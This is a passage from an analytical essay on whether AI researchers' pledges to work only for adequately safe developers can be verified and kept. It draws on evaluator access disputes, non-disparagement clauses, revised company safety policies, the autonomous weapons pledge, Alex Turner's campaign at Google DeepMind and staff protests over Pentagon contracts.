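Evaluators see what a company agrees to show them. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's version of the same report (2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigation covered nothing after 13 July, so Ruth has to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page report for the days that followed. She could learn the most about command from those days, because they would show who took charge and how quickly they acted.

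A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and thought the law should require it after a sufficiently severe incident if companies wouldn't grant it voluntarily.

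Companies can also choose who examines them. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A month later, it announced employee-like access for METR. If Ruth required only that a company let outsiders test its models, she could have argued that autumn either that Anthropic met her criterion or that it didn't.

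How much evaluators can publish also varies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important from it beyond what METR noted in the text. Anthropic's redactions in November were much more extensive, probably because facts about how a company speeds up its research are more useful to competitors than facts about how its agents misbehave.

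Even a parliamentary committee has had trouble getting the redacted evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland refused, and accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

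Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that others can evaluate the evaluators. If they publish only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and nobody will be able to tell. Cotra thought a careful reader of the Hugging Face report could interpret it about as well as its writers, which was not true of the November report.

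Money is a less obvious problem at METR, which took no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of the company's models for the work. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But even an evaluator without shares has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that it has resisted this pressure so far.

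Much of what companies disclose is still voluntary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was impressed by how much alarming information Anthropic chose to reveal in August, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it", and Ruth would have to make the same assumption.

### Why Ruth can't simply ask an employee

Employees know much of what an outsider wants to find out about a company, but their contracts usually forbid them to disclose it. Some contracts have also stopped people from giving their opinions after they left. The agreement that Saunders encountered on leaving OpenAI put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company, and barred them from mentioning that this clause existed. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed it in *Vox* in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the clause.

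Ruth can learn nothing from the silence of people who keep to such a clause. Suppose one in ten people who leave a good company would criticise it to her, and six in ten who leave a bad one would. If she talks to five former employees who are free to speak, the chance of hearing no criticism is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, for the good company and 0.4⁵, or 1 per cent, for the bad one. Hearing none would be strong evidence that the company is good. If all five had signed OpenAI's old agreement and kept to it, she would hear no criticism whether the company was good or bad.

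In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them came from legal activities.

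California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. The report must also go to certain recipients, such as the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

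None of this protects an employee who warns Ruth informally. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so Ruth may not be able to tell which companies the reports concern.

Ruth can still ask a company for its confidentiality and exit agreements before she accepts a job. The DeepMind contract that Sofia Liguori published includes a lifelong ban on disparagement, which shows that such clauses didn't disappear in 2024. If a company won't show Ruth what she would have to sign on leaving, she should discount any praise from its former staff.

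### When a company changes its promises

A correct judgement that a developer is adequate can go out of date. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter doesn't name anyone to estimate that chance or decide whether a rival is safety-conscious, so OpenAI can judge both for itself. An applicant in 2018 might reasonably have seen the clause as evidence of commitment to the common good. Eight years later, OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic and Google, and outsiders can't show whether the condition has been met.

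Anthropic's promises were more specific, and it has revised them several times. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, shortly before a stricter security standard first applied to one of its models, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The same revision introduced regular Risk Reports, which gave outsiders much of the evidence that METR has since examined.

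The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts". Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. A company can have good reasons to revise a policy, such as learning that a test doesn't work or that a safeguard is unnecessary. But someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because it had promised to pause now works for a company that no longer makes that promise.

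If Ruth's pledge applies only when she is hired, she can stay even if her employer later stops meeting the criteria. New signers will refuse to join a company that lowers its standards, but the company keeps everyone it has already recruited. It would therefore do best to look careful while it was small and hiring quickly, and relax later. Testing the employer against the criteria every year removes this advantage.

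It also makes Ruth's career depend on small changes in a grade. OpenAI scored 2.28 in July, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. If the pledge had required a C+, its signers at OpenAI would have had to resign over two hundredths of a point, and replacing one panellist might have changed the score by more than that. A yearly test should therefore have some tolerance, such as requiring signers to leave only after two failures in a row or a serious breach.

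### Three applicants and one company

Cedar is an invented AI developer that has offered jobs to Ruth and two other engineers, Omar and Lena. It has published a safety framework and reports incidents on time. A public index gives it a C+ overall and a D for existential safety. Outside specialists have confirmed that its security meets RAND's level 3, which is too weak to stop a major government. Two of its board members have said publicly that aligning AGI will be easy.

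| Applicant | Test | Deciding fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Adequate on all six of Yudkowsky's criteria | The two board members don't understand the difficulty of alignment, and a government could steal the code | Refuse |
| Omar | C+ or better in the public index | Cedar has a C+ | Accept until the next edition |
| Lena | Meets California's legal requirements | No regulator has found a violation | Accept |

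Ruth can reach her verdict without inside information, because one visible failure is enough to reject a company. She could hardly ever approve one from outside, because she would have to confirm that it passed all six criteria. Lena's test is easy to apply, but most of Cedar's competitors pass it, so it gives Cedar no reason to do more than the law requires.

Six months later, the index lowers Cedar's grade to a C. Omar has to leave, though Lena can stay. Then an evaluator with inside access reports that Cedar used a new model internally for months without sending the state the risk summaries it owed. Lena must decide whether the evaluator's finding is enough or to wait for the attorney general, who may take a year.

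The disagreement also reduces the pressure all three can exert. In the earlier hiring model, 240 pledgers worth $5 million each could justify a $1 billion reform. If they divide equally among the three tests, Cedar can hire Omar's and Lena's groups without reforming. Only Ruth's 80 stay away, which costs the company $400 million, less than the reform would, so it has no financial reason to reform.

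### Naming a judge, a date and a rule for withdrawal

Signers who want to act together therefore have to agree on a single judge of adequacy. No existing organisation is quite suited to the role. The Future of Life Institute grades companies but works mainly from public evidence. METR has access to much more evidence, but it investigates particular questions and doesn't declare companies adequate. A regulator can demand documents, but it enforces the law, which sets a lower standard than most signers want.

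The signers could instead appoint a small panel, with no shares in any developer, to read the index and the evaluators' findings and decide whether each company is adequate. The pledge should specify how the panel treats missing evidence. If a company automatically fails when it refuses to give an agreed evaluator access, it will lose recruits by being secretive. The rule for redactions should be more lenient, because a project with adequate closure would insist on some. The panel might accept them if the evaluator publicly confirmed that the redacted evidence supported its conclusion.

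Each approval also needs a date. METR's review of the August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July and came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made in that time what used to be more than seven months' progress. Approval could expire after a year, or as soon as a company weakened a policy the panel had relied on.

Finally, signers need to know what to do when the panel withdraws approval from a company where they already work. If they all had to resign the next day, the company would have no chance to keep them by fixing the problem. With a notice period, it would know exactly what it had to change and how many people it would lose otherwise. The pledge should also say what happens if the panel dissolves or loses its sources. Perhaps existing approvals would run out, and signers would have a few months to agree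 on a successor. Ruth might then promise to join a frontier developer only if the panel had approved it within the past twelve months, and to resign if the panel withdrew its approval and did not restore it within ninety days.

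## Whether people keep their pledges when it costs them

Ruth would lose nothing by signing that promise, but if the panel withdrew its approval two years later, she would have to give up her salary, her unvested shares and colleagues she liked to keep it. The closest test of what people do then comes from a pledge about weapons that thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, have signed since 2018. In 2026, some of its best-known signers had to decide what the pledge required of them when their employer sold AI to the Pentagon.

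### What the signers promised

The Future of Life Institute announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* in Stockholm in July 2018 with the support of more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell signed as individuals. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* also lists Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research and later its chief scientist.

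Signers agree that a machine should never decide to take a human life. They promise not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and not to "support" anyone else in doing so.

The pledge doesn't mention employers. A signer whose company builds such a weapon must presumably stay off the project, but it's unclear whether she must also object, resign, or stop improving other products that the weapon relies on. Nobody is responsible for answering these questions or checking what signers do.

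Whether a scientist has kept the pledge depends largely on what counts as "support". On a narrow reading, improving a general-purpose model doesn't count, even if an army later uses the model in a weapon. On a broad reading it does, at least if the scientist knows that his employer sells the model to an army that wants such weapons. But the broad reading is hard to limit, because it might also cover the people who design the chips or sell the cloud storage.

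A signer at Google, such as Dean, didn't have to choose between these readings in 2018, because the pledge matched what the company had already said it would do. Google had just decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, as Nolan (2026) recounts, and had promised not to build AI for weapons.

### Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner worked on AI safety as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending the first months of 2026 trying to get senior people to act on commitments like this one. In January, after federal officers enforcing immigration law killed two people, he asked Google to stop selling cloud services to the officers' agencies. In February, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it allowed "all lawful use" of its models. Turner expected Google to accept the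 same terms and shifted his campaign to preventing that.

Turner concentrated on Dean, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for Google. Dean had spoken publicly against autonomous weapons that month, and AI Directory reported him as saying that his position hadn't changed since he signed the pledge. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal. In March he also helped persuade Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Dean was the only Google executive Turner knew of who spoke out while the company stayed silent.

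Turner wanted Dean to go further and tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would leave if the company signed. Turner thought the 2018 pledge already committed Dean to this. He spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal to give Dean something specific to ask for. It would have barred weapons that attack without appropriate human control over each engagement, and AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation. A review body reporting to the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and a yearly internal report would have disclosed when managers overruled it.

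Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never got their verdict. In April, Google signed a contract allowing "any lawful government purpose", with only a non-binding statement against autonomous weapons.

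Turner left on 9 June without another job, having declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Nothing in his account indicates that he had signed the 2018 pledge.

### What Russell's association did

Turner also sought help outside Google. On 25 February he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs. He asked Russell for a public statement, and he says Russell agreed without hedging and promised to hold a vote of the association's members.

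Russell was more cautious in the closing session, which Turner recorded. Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and defended a company's right to refuse a sale. But he said it seemed to be up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand, and that the association would try to poll its members if it had time. Mark Nitzberg, its interim executive director, promised more firmly that the association would ask members for their opinions, and he encouraged others in the audience to join. Turner paid $75 to become a member.

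No poll or statement followed. According to Turner, Nitzberg said at various times that the association needed longer to draft a statement, didn't know which principle to cite, and saw "pros and cons" in joining the news cycle. He later said that Anthropic had made its own statement, so the association no longer needed to make one.

The weapons pledge didn't oblige Russell to defend Anthropic in public, and he didn't work for a company that was selling AI to the Pentagon. If he broke a promise, it was the one about the poll. His condition about time covers the first few days, but Google didn't sign until two months later.

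### What rests on Turner's word

Turner warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. Dean, Russell, Nitzberg and Hassabis don't seem to have published replies.

| Claim | Evidence besides Turner's word |
|---|---|
| Dean signed the pledge and still supported it in February 2026 | Reports from 2018 and Dean's own posts |
| About 250 staff petitioned Dean | The *New York Times* reported the petition |
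| Dean signed the brief for Anthropic | The brief is a public court document |
| The association announced a poll | Turner's recording of the session |
| Nitzberg gave several reasons for cancelling it | None |
| Dean didn't take up the review body | None |
| Hassabis asked for an evaluation that never came | None |
| Dean never threatened to resign | None, and Turner calls it a guess |

The last claim matters most for judging whether Dean kept his pledge. Turner infers it from the contract, which he thinks would have included at least some binding restrictions if Dean had threatened to leave. But a threat could have failed. Suppose it was equally likely that Dean did or didn't make one, and that the contract would have included binding restrictions 60 per cent of the time with a threat and 10 per cent of the time without one. Since the contract has none, the chance that Dean made a threat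 falls from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent. This gives Turner's guess some support but doesn't come close to proving it.

On 5 August, Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company with a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported Pichai's statement that they were leaving on good terms and that Google was investing in the new company. Turner quotes an article that attributes the decision to the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner acknowledged that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon contract, but wrote that Dean had "honored his 2018 pledge".

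Dean no longer builds models for Google, so he now complies with even the broad reading of his pledge. But Ruth wants to know whether a pledge can make people do something costly that they otherwise wouldn't, and Dean may well have left for the start-up even if he had never signed one. Hassabis handed over daily control of DeepMind on the same day, according to Fortune (2026), but stayed on as its chairman.

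Other people also left over the contract. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned in June. When Turner wrote, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over it. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who published her employment agreement, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the contract. She resigned almost six months later (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report that several more DeepMind staff had resigned or were leaving.

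We can't infer from a few famous cases how many of the 5,218 signers have kept their word. A roboticist could have kept the pledge by turning down a weapons project without anyone noticing. Nobody seems to have surveyed the signers.

### Promises that companies made

Google's own record is clearer, because the company published its promise and later removed it. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, Hassabis said the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. According to Turner, the principles led Google to abandon its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. Fortune (2025) reported that Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

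Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, but later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replied that a principle is meant to bind people in advance, so that they can't justify an exception when keeping it becomes inconvenient. A rule to weigh benefits against harms can't do that, because the people tempted to break it also judge whether the benefits are large enough.

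But Hassabis has a serious argument against fixed promises. He told his biographer that anyone who draws bright lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. He also said that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies needed help from AI companies. A signer could honestly change their mind for such reasons. Turner allows for this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He thinks a signer in Hassabis's position can explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. He objects to signers who do none of these.

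Google's ethics reviewers could still stop some projects after the company dropped the promise. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. That review concerned a specific weapon, but under a contract that allows any lawful use, Google may never learn about the uses its reviewers would have rejected.

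Anthropic kept its promise on weapons under heavier pressure. It refused to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract, though it couldn't be sure Amazon and Google would keep selling it computing power if the government blacklisted it. In the same month, it dropped its older promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The restrictions named two uses, and the Pentagon had set a deadline for removing them, so everyone could see whether Anthropic had given in. A pause would have put it further behind every month, with no obvious end.

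### Earlier pledges by scientists and engineers

Scientists and engineers have made similar promises before, but few of those promises led to a test as clear as the one at Google.

| Pledge | Signers | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Star Wars boycott, 1985–86 | About 6,500 | Not to seek or accept money from the missile-defence programme |
| Never Again, 2016 | More than 2,800 | Not to build databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin, and to resign rather than comply |
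| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | 5,218 | Not to take part in or support such weapons |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 authors of a joint article | No pledge as such, but a call for nobody to create mirror bacteria without strong evidence of safety |

The Star Wars boycott began among physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois who thought President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was dangerous and wouldn't work. More than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments joined. Signers promised not to accept the programme's money, so it was clear what would break the promise, and grant records could have shown who had broken it. Nobody seems to have published such a check. Most signers probably gave up little by keeping the promise, since the programme's managers had no reason to fund, say, a cosmologist. The managers said they had more university applicants than they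 could pay for.

Technology workers wrote the Never Again pledge after the 2016 election, when they feared that Donald Trump would order a registry of Muslims. Unlike the weapons pledge, it specified how signers would respond to misuse by their employer. They would try to correct it from inside, then speak out publicly, and finally resign if the company forced them to take part. No Muslim registry followed, so signers never faced the situation the pledge was written for. Later cases were harder to judge. When Google sold cloud services to immigration agencies, for example, a signer could argue that renting out computers was different from building a database to target people by origin.

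Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards it and gave up that goal. They expected a mirror organism to be at least a decade away, so they were mostly giving up a distant ambition. They also asked funders not to support the research, which would make it harder for anyone who changed their mind to get money for it.

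Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, has better data than any of these, because members can record their donations each year. Its evaluation covering 2020 to 2022 found that a smaller share of members recorded donations as the years passed, but that those who still did gave more, roughly making up for the rest. A pledge can therefore keep raising money for years even if many of the people who made it stop giving. Some of the members who recorded nothing may also have been giving.

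An employment pledge is harder to keep than a pledge to donate. A donor gives up a similar share of her income each year, can plan for it, and rarely has an employer who wants her to stop. A researcher who pledges to work only for certain organisations may lose nothing for five years and then most of her income in a month. Broken employment pledges are also harder to make up for. If half of Giving What We Can's members leave and the rest give twice as much, charities get the same amount of money, but engineers who resign as promised can't make up for those who stay.

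### Making a pledge easier to keep

The difference between the weapons pledge and Anthropic's contract suggests that a pledge should name the event that triggers it and the act that must follow. In 2006, the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found that people who made such plans were considerably more likely to reach their goals. Most of the goals were things like exercising, which is much easier than resigning, so the effect may be weaker for Ruth. But the wording would at least make it harder for her to misjudge whether it was time to act.

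A weapons pledge in this form might read: "If my employer lets a military use our models without a binding ban on autonomous weapons, I will give notice within 30 days." Dean would have known in April whether it applied to him. He might also have refused to sign it, which would have been useful for the organisers to know.

The signer also needs to prepare for the cost. Turner worried that Pichai could break up a group of senior employees by offering them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. Ruth probably won't receive such an offer, but she may have a mortgage or a visa that depends on her job. If she spends $8,000 a month, she needs $96,000 in savings to last a year without pay. She could save that while she is well paid and avoid expenses that only her present salary can cover.

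Ruth could even leave a deposit with a friend and forfeit it if she stayed after her employer failed the criteria. Researchers in the Philippines offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 per cent accepted, but the group offered the account, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a group that was not offered it. Ruth's deposit would have to be large to change her decision by itself. Losing $20,000 won't outweigh $500,000 in unvested shares, though it might be enough if she were already close to leaving.

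Somebody must also notice if a signer stays at an organisation that fails the criteria. Before a Michigan election in 2006, political scientists sent some households a letter showing who in the neighbourhood had voted, and promised to send an updated list after it. About 38 per cent of recipients voted, compared with 30 per cent of people who got no letter. Voting takes less courage than resigning, but signers would probably also care what their friends thought. When Turner joined DeepMind, an acquaintance offered to promise to consider him "a massive jerk" if he ever did anything selfish because of his Google shares.

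The pledge at the end of the last section requires signers to resign within ninety days if the panel withdraws its approval. The panel could also ask each signer once a year where they work, and publish the names of those who stayed past the deadline. The organisers would still need to help support signers who resign. If 24 signers had to resign at once, paying each of them $8,000 a month for six months would cost about $1.15 million. This is a large sum for volunteers, but a few wealthy donors could cover it.

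### If many signers will give way

Turner, writing as turntrout, concluded that "pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power." A participant in the 2026 discussion of employee pledges agreed, arguing from Turner's story that if people who had pledged in public made excuses and said nothing when tested, there was no reason to expect researchers to keep a promise not to work at AI companies. Turner thinks broken pledges also do lasting damage, because whoever negotiates with the signers learns that they won't act even when a company crosses their clearest line. He would rather rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and, eventually, legislation.

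A pledge not to take a job may be easier to keep than a pledge to leave one. Ruth can turn down an offer from a developer without losing anything she already has, but Dean would have had to give up a position he had spent 27 years earning. Turner's story therefore more closely resembles the part of an adequacy pledge that requires signers to resign.

Supporters of pledges can also reply that a promise does some good even if many people break it, because worried researchers learn from it that they aren't alone. Some evidence for this comes from Google. Turner posted about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel, and one message drew more than 125 heart reactions. He privately invited the people who had reacted to sign the petition to Dean. The 2018 pledge also helped him, because he could ask Dean to act on a view Dean had already declared.

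But knowing that others agreed did not get anyone to confront Pichai. Several senior employees had signalled to Turner that they would take a stand if Dean did. In Granovetter's terms, each was waiting for Dean to go first, and as far as Turner could tell, he never did.

How much broken promises matter depends on the purpose of the pledge. If the organisers want to show that many researchers are worried, 5,000 signatures are informative even if only half the signers would resign. If they want to bargain with a company, they need signers who will resign. In the earlier hiring model, 240 pledgers worth $5 million each could justify a $1 billion reform. But if managers expect only 60 per cent to keep their word, the threat is worth $720 million and the company won't reform. If managers expect 95 per cent of a smaller group of 215 to keep their word, the threat is worth about $1.02 billion. The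 organisers might therefore gain by turning away anyone who hasn't worked out how they would live without the job.

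## Whether losing staff changes what a company does

A company that believes its staff will resign may still let them leave if meeting their demands would harm it more than losing them. Managers at Google and OpenAI have faced this choice several times since 2018.

| Case | Who acted | How hard they were to replace | What they did or threatened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 staff | Hard only in large numbers | Signed a letter; at least a dozen resigned | Let the contract lapse |
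| OpenAI, removal of Sam Altman, 2023 | 747 of 770 staff | Impossible to replace all at once | Threatened to move to Microsoft | Reinstated Altman |
| Google DeepMind, military customers, 2024 | Nearly 200 staff | Probably hard, since they worked in the AI division | Signed a letter | Took no decisive action |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract, 2026 | An unknown number of staff, plus customers | At least one was senior | Protested; at least one resigned | Apologised and promised to renegotiate parts |
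| Google, Pentagon contract, 2026 | About 600 staff, later about 1,000 | They included over 20 directors and vice-presidents | Signed a letter; a few resigned | Kept the contract |

### Google gives up Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. Most staff outside its cloud division didn't hear about the contract until the following February. Thousands then signed a letter asking the company to cancel it, and some resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. According to Fortune (2018), the head of the cloud division, Diane Greene, promised in April that Google would take on no more work of this kind until it had written ethical principles. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018)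 reported that on 1 June she told staff the contract would end in March 2019 and there would be no follow-on contract.

The protest very probably caused this decision. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion. The company also had no obvious business reason to stop. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), later reports revealed that Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million.

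The hiring model uses an invented cost of $5 million per resignation. At that rate, three resignations would cost Google as much as losing a $15 million contract, and 50 as much as losing a $250 million one. A dozen people had left and 4,000 had complained, so managers had reason to fear that 50 might leave. Google could also give in without breaking a contract, by declining to renew one.

The staff won less than they might have hoped. The principles Google adopted in 2018 ruled out weapons but still allowed sales to the military, and Palantir, a defence software company, later took on Maven work. Google removed the ban on weapons in 2025. But in March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, because it had dropped a contract under staff pressure and might do so again.

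### The revolt that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The following Monday, staff published a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign, and warning that the signers might leave to join him at a new Microsoft subsidiary. The letter had just over 500 signatures when InformationWeek reported it in *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, and 747, or 97 per cent of the company, by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back within days, but Hetzner (2023) reported in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that experts still expected some staff to leave.

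Investors were pressing the board too, so the outcome wasn't due to the staff alone. But the directors could hardly have run OpenAI with only the 23 people who hadn't signed. The threat was also unusually easy to carry out. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reported that the signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and would have lost that money if the company collapsed.

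An engineer who joined a halt to AGI development would have neither of these advantages. No rival would promise her a job while she refused to work on AGI, and her shares would probably fall in value if the halt succeeded.

The revolt is also a problem for anyone who wants a board to be able to stop a dangerous project, because a workforce strong enough to make a company slow down can also protect a leader the board wants to restrain. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, but the staff made that authority useless in five days. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI at the time, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that three directors focused on AGI safety had lost their seats in the affair. The board had barely explained its decision and many employees trusted Altman, so the staff weren't necessarily opposing safety.

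### Two Pentagon contracts in 2026

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use before signing its own contract with the Pentagon in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

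The protest seems to have won a concession. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance in the United States. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract. He also warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine this one. It's hard to say how much the staff contributed, because the boycott alone gave OpenAI a commercial reason to apologise.

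Google faced less criticism from outside. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to The Next Web, they pointed out that Google couldn't monitor how the Pentagon used its models on isolated classified networks. They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harm only if it rejected "any classified workloads", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

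Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Its managers had probably made up their minds before they read the letter, though Alex Turner and others had been campaigning inside the company for two months. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, and Google told staff that it worked "proudly" with the military.

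Some people left over the following months. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) recounts that Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, resigned in October and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI. Google replied that it reviewed such contracts against its AI principles and gave staff safe ways to raise concerns, but it kept the contract.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

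The 2026 protest was much smaller. Bloomberg estimated that the 4,000 signers in 2018 were about 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff. Google's parent company, Alphabet, now employs more than 180,000 people, so the 1,000 signers in 2026 are just over 0.5 per cent of its staff.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks the company has made organising harder. She told Fortune that it had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon contract or the letter because Google had never announced that it was negotiating. Staff also found out late about Maven in 2018, but the news then spread on internal message boards.

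Laura Nolan also blamed layoffs, which make engineers less willing to risk their jobs. Layoffs probably matter less for leading AI researchers, whom rivals are eager to hire (OpenAI's safety team approached Turner when he was leaving). But even they may be afraid to speak out. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, told the BBC that people at Google feared reprisals and felt watched.

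By 2026, most of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms. A Google spokesperson described the company as part of "a broad consortium" of suppliers, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google could argue that refusing would change nothing, since the Pentagon could buy from another company. An engineer who wanted to avoid military work also had fewer places to go, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed too.

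The most important change seems to be that a company now has more to lose by refusing military work. The Next Web argues that Google could afford to drop Maven in 2018 because its advertising business didn't depend on military money. By 2026 the market for classified AI was worth tens of billions of dollars, and the Pentagon had shown what it might do to a company that refused. It had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

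Google Cloud earned $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Losing a tenth of that to a similar order would have cost it about $10 billion a year. If each engineer's departure cost $5 million, 2,000 would have had to leave to cause the same loss, twice as many as signed the letter. Only a handful are known to have resigned.

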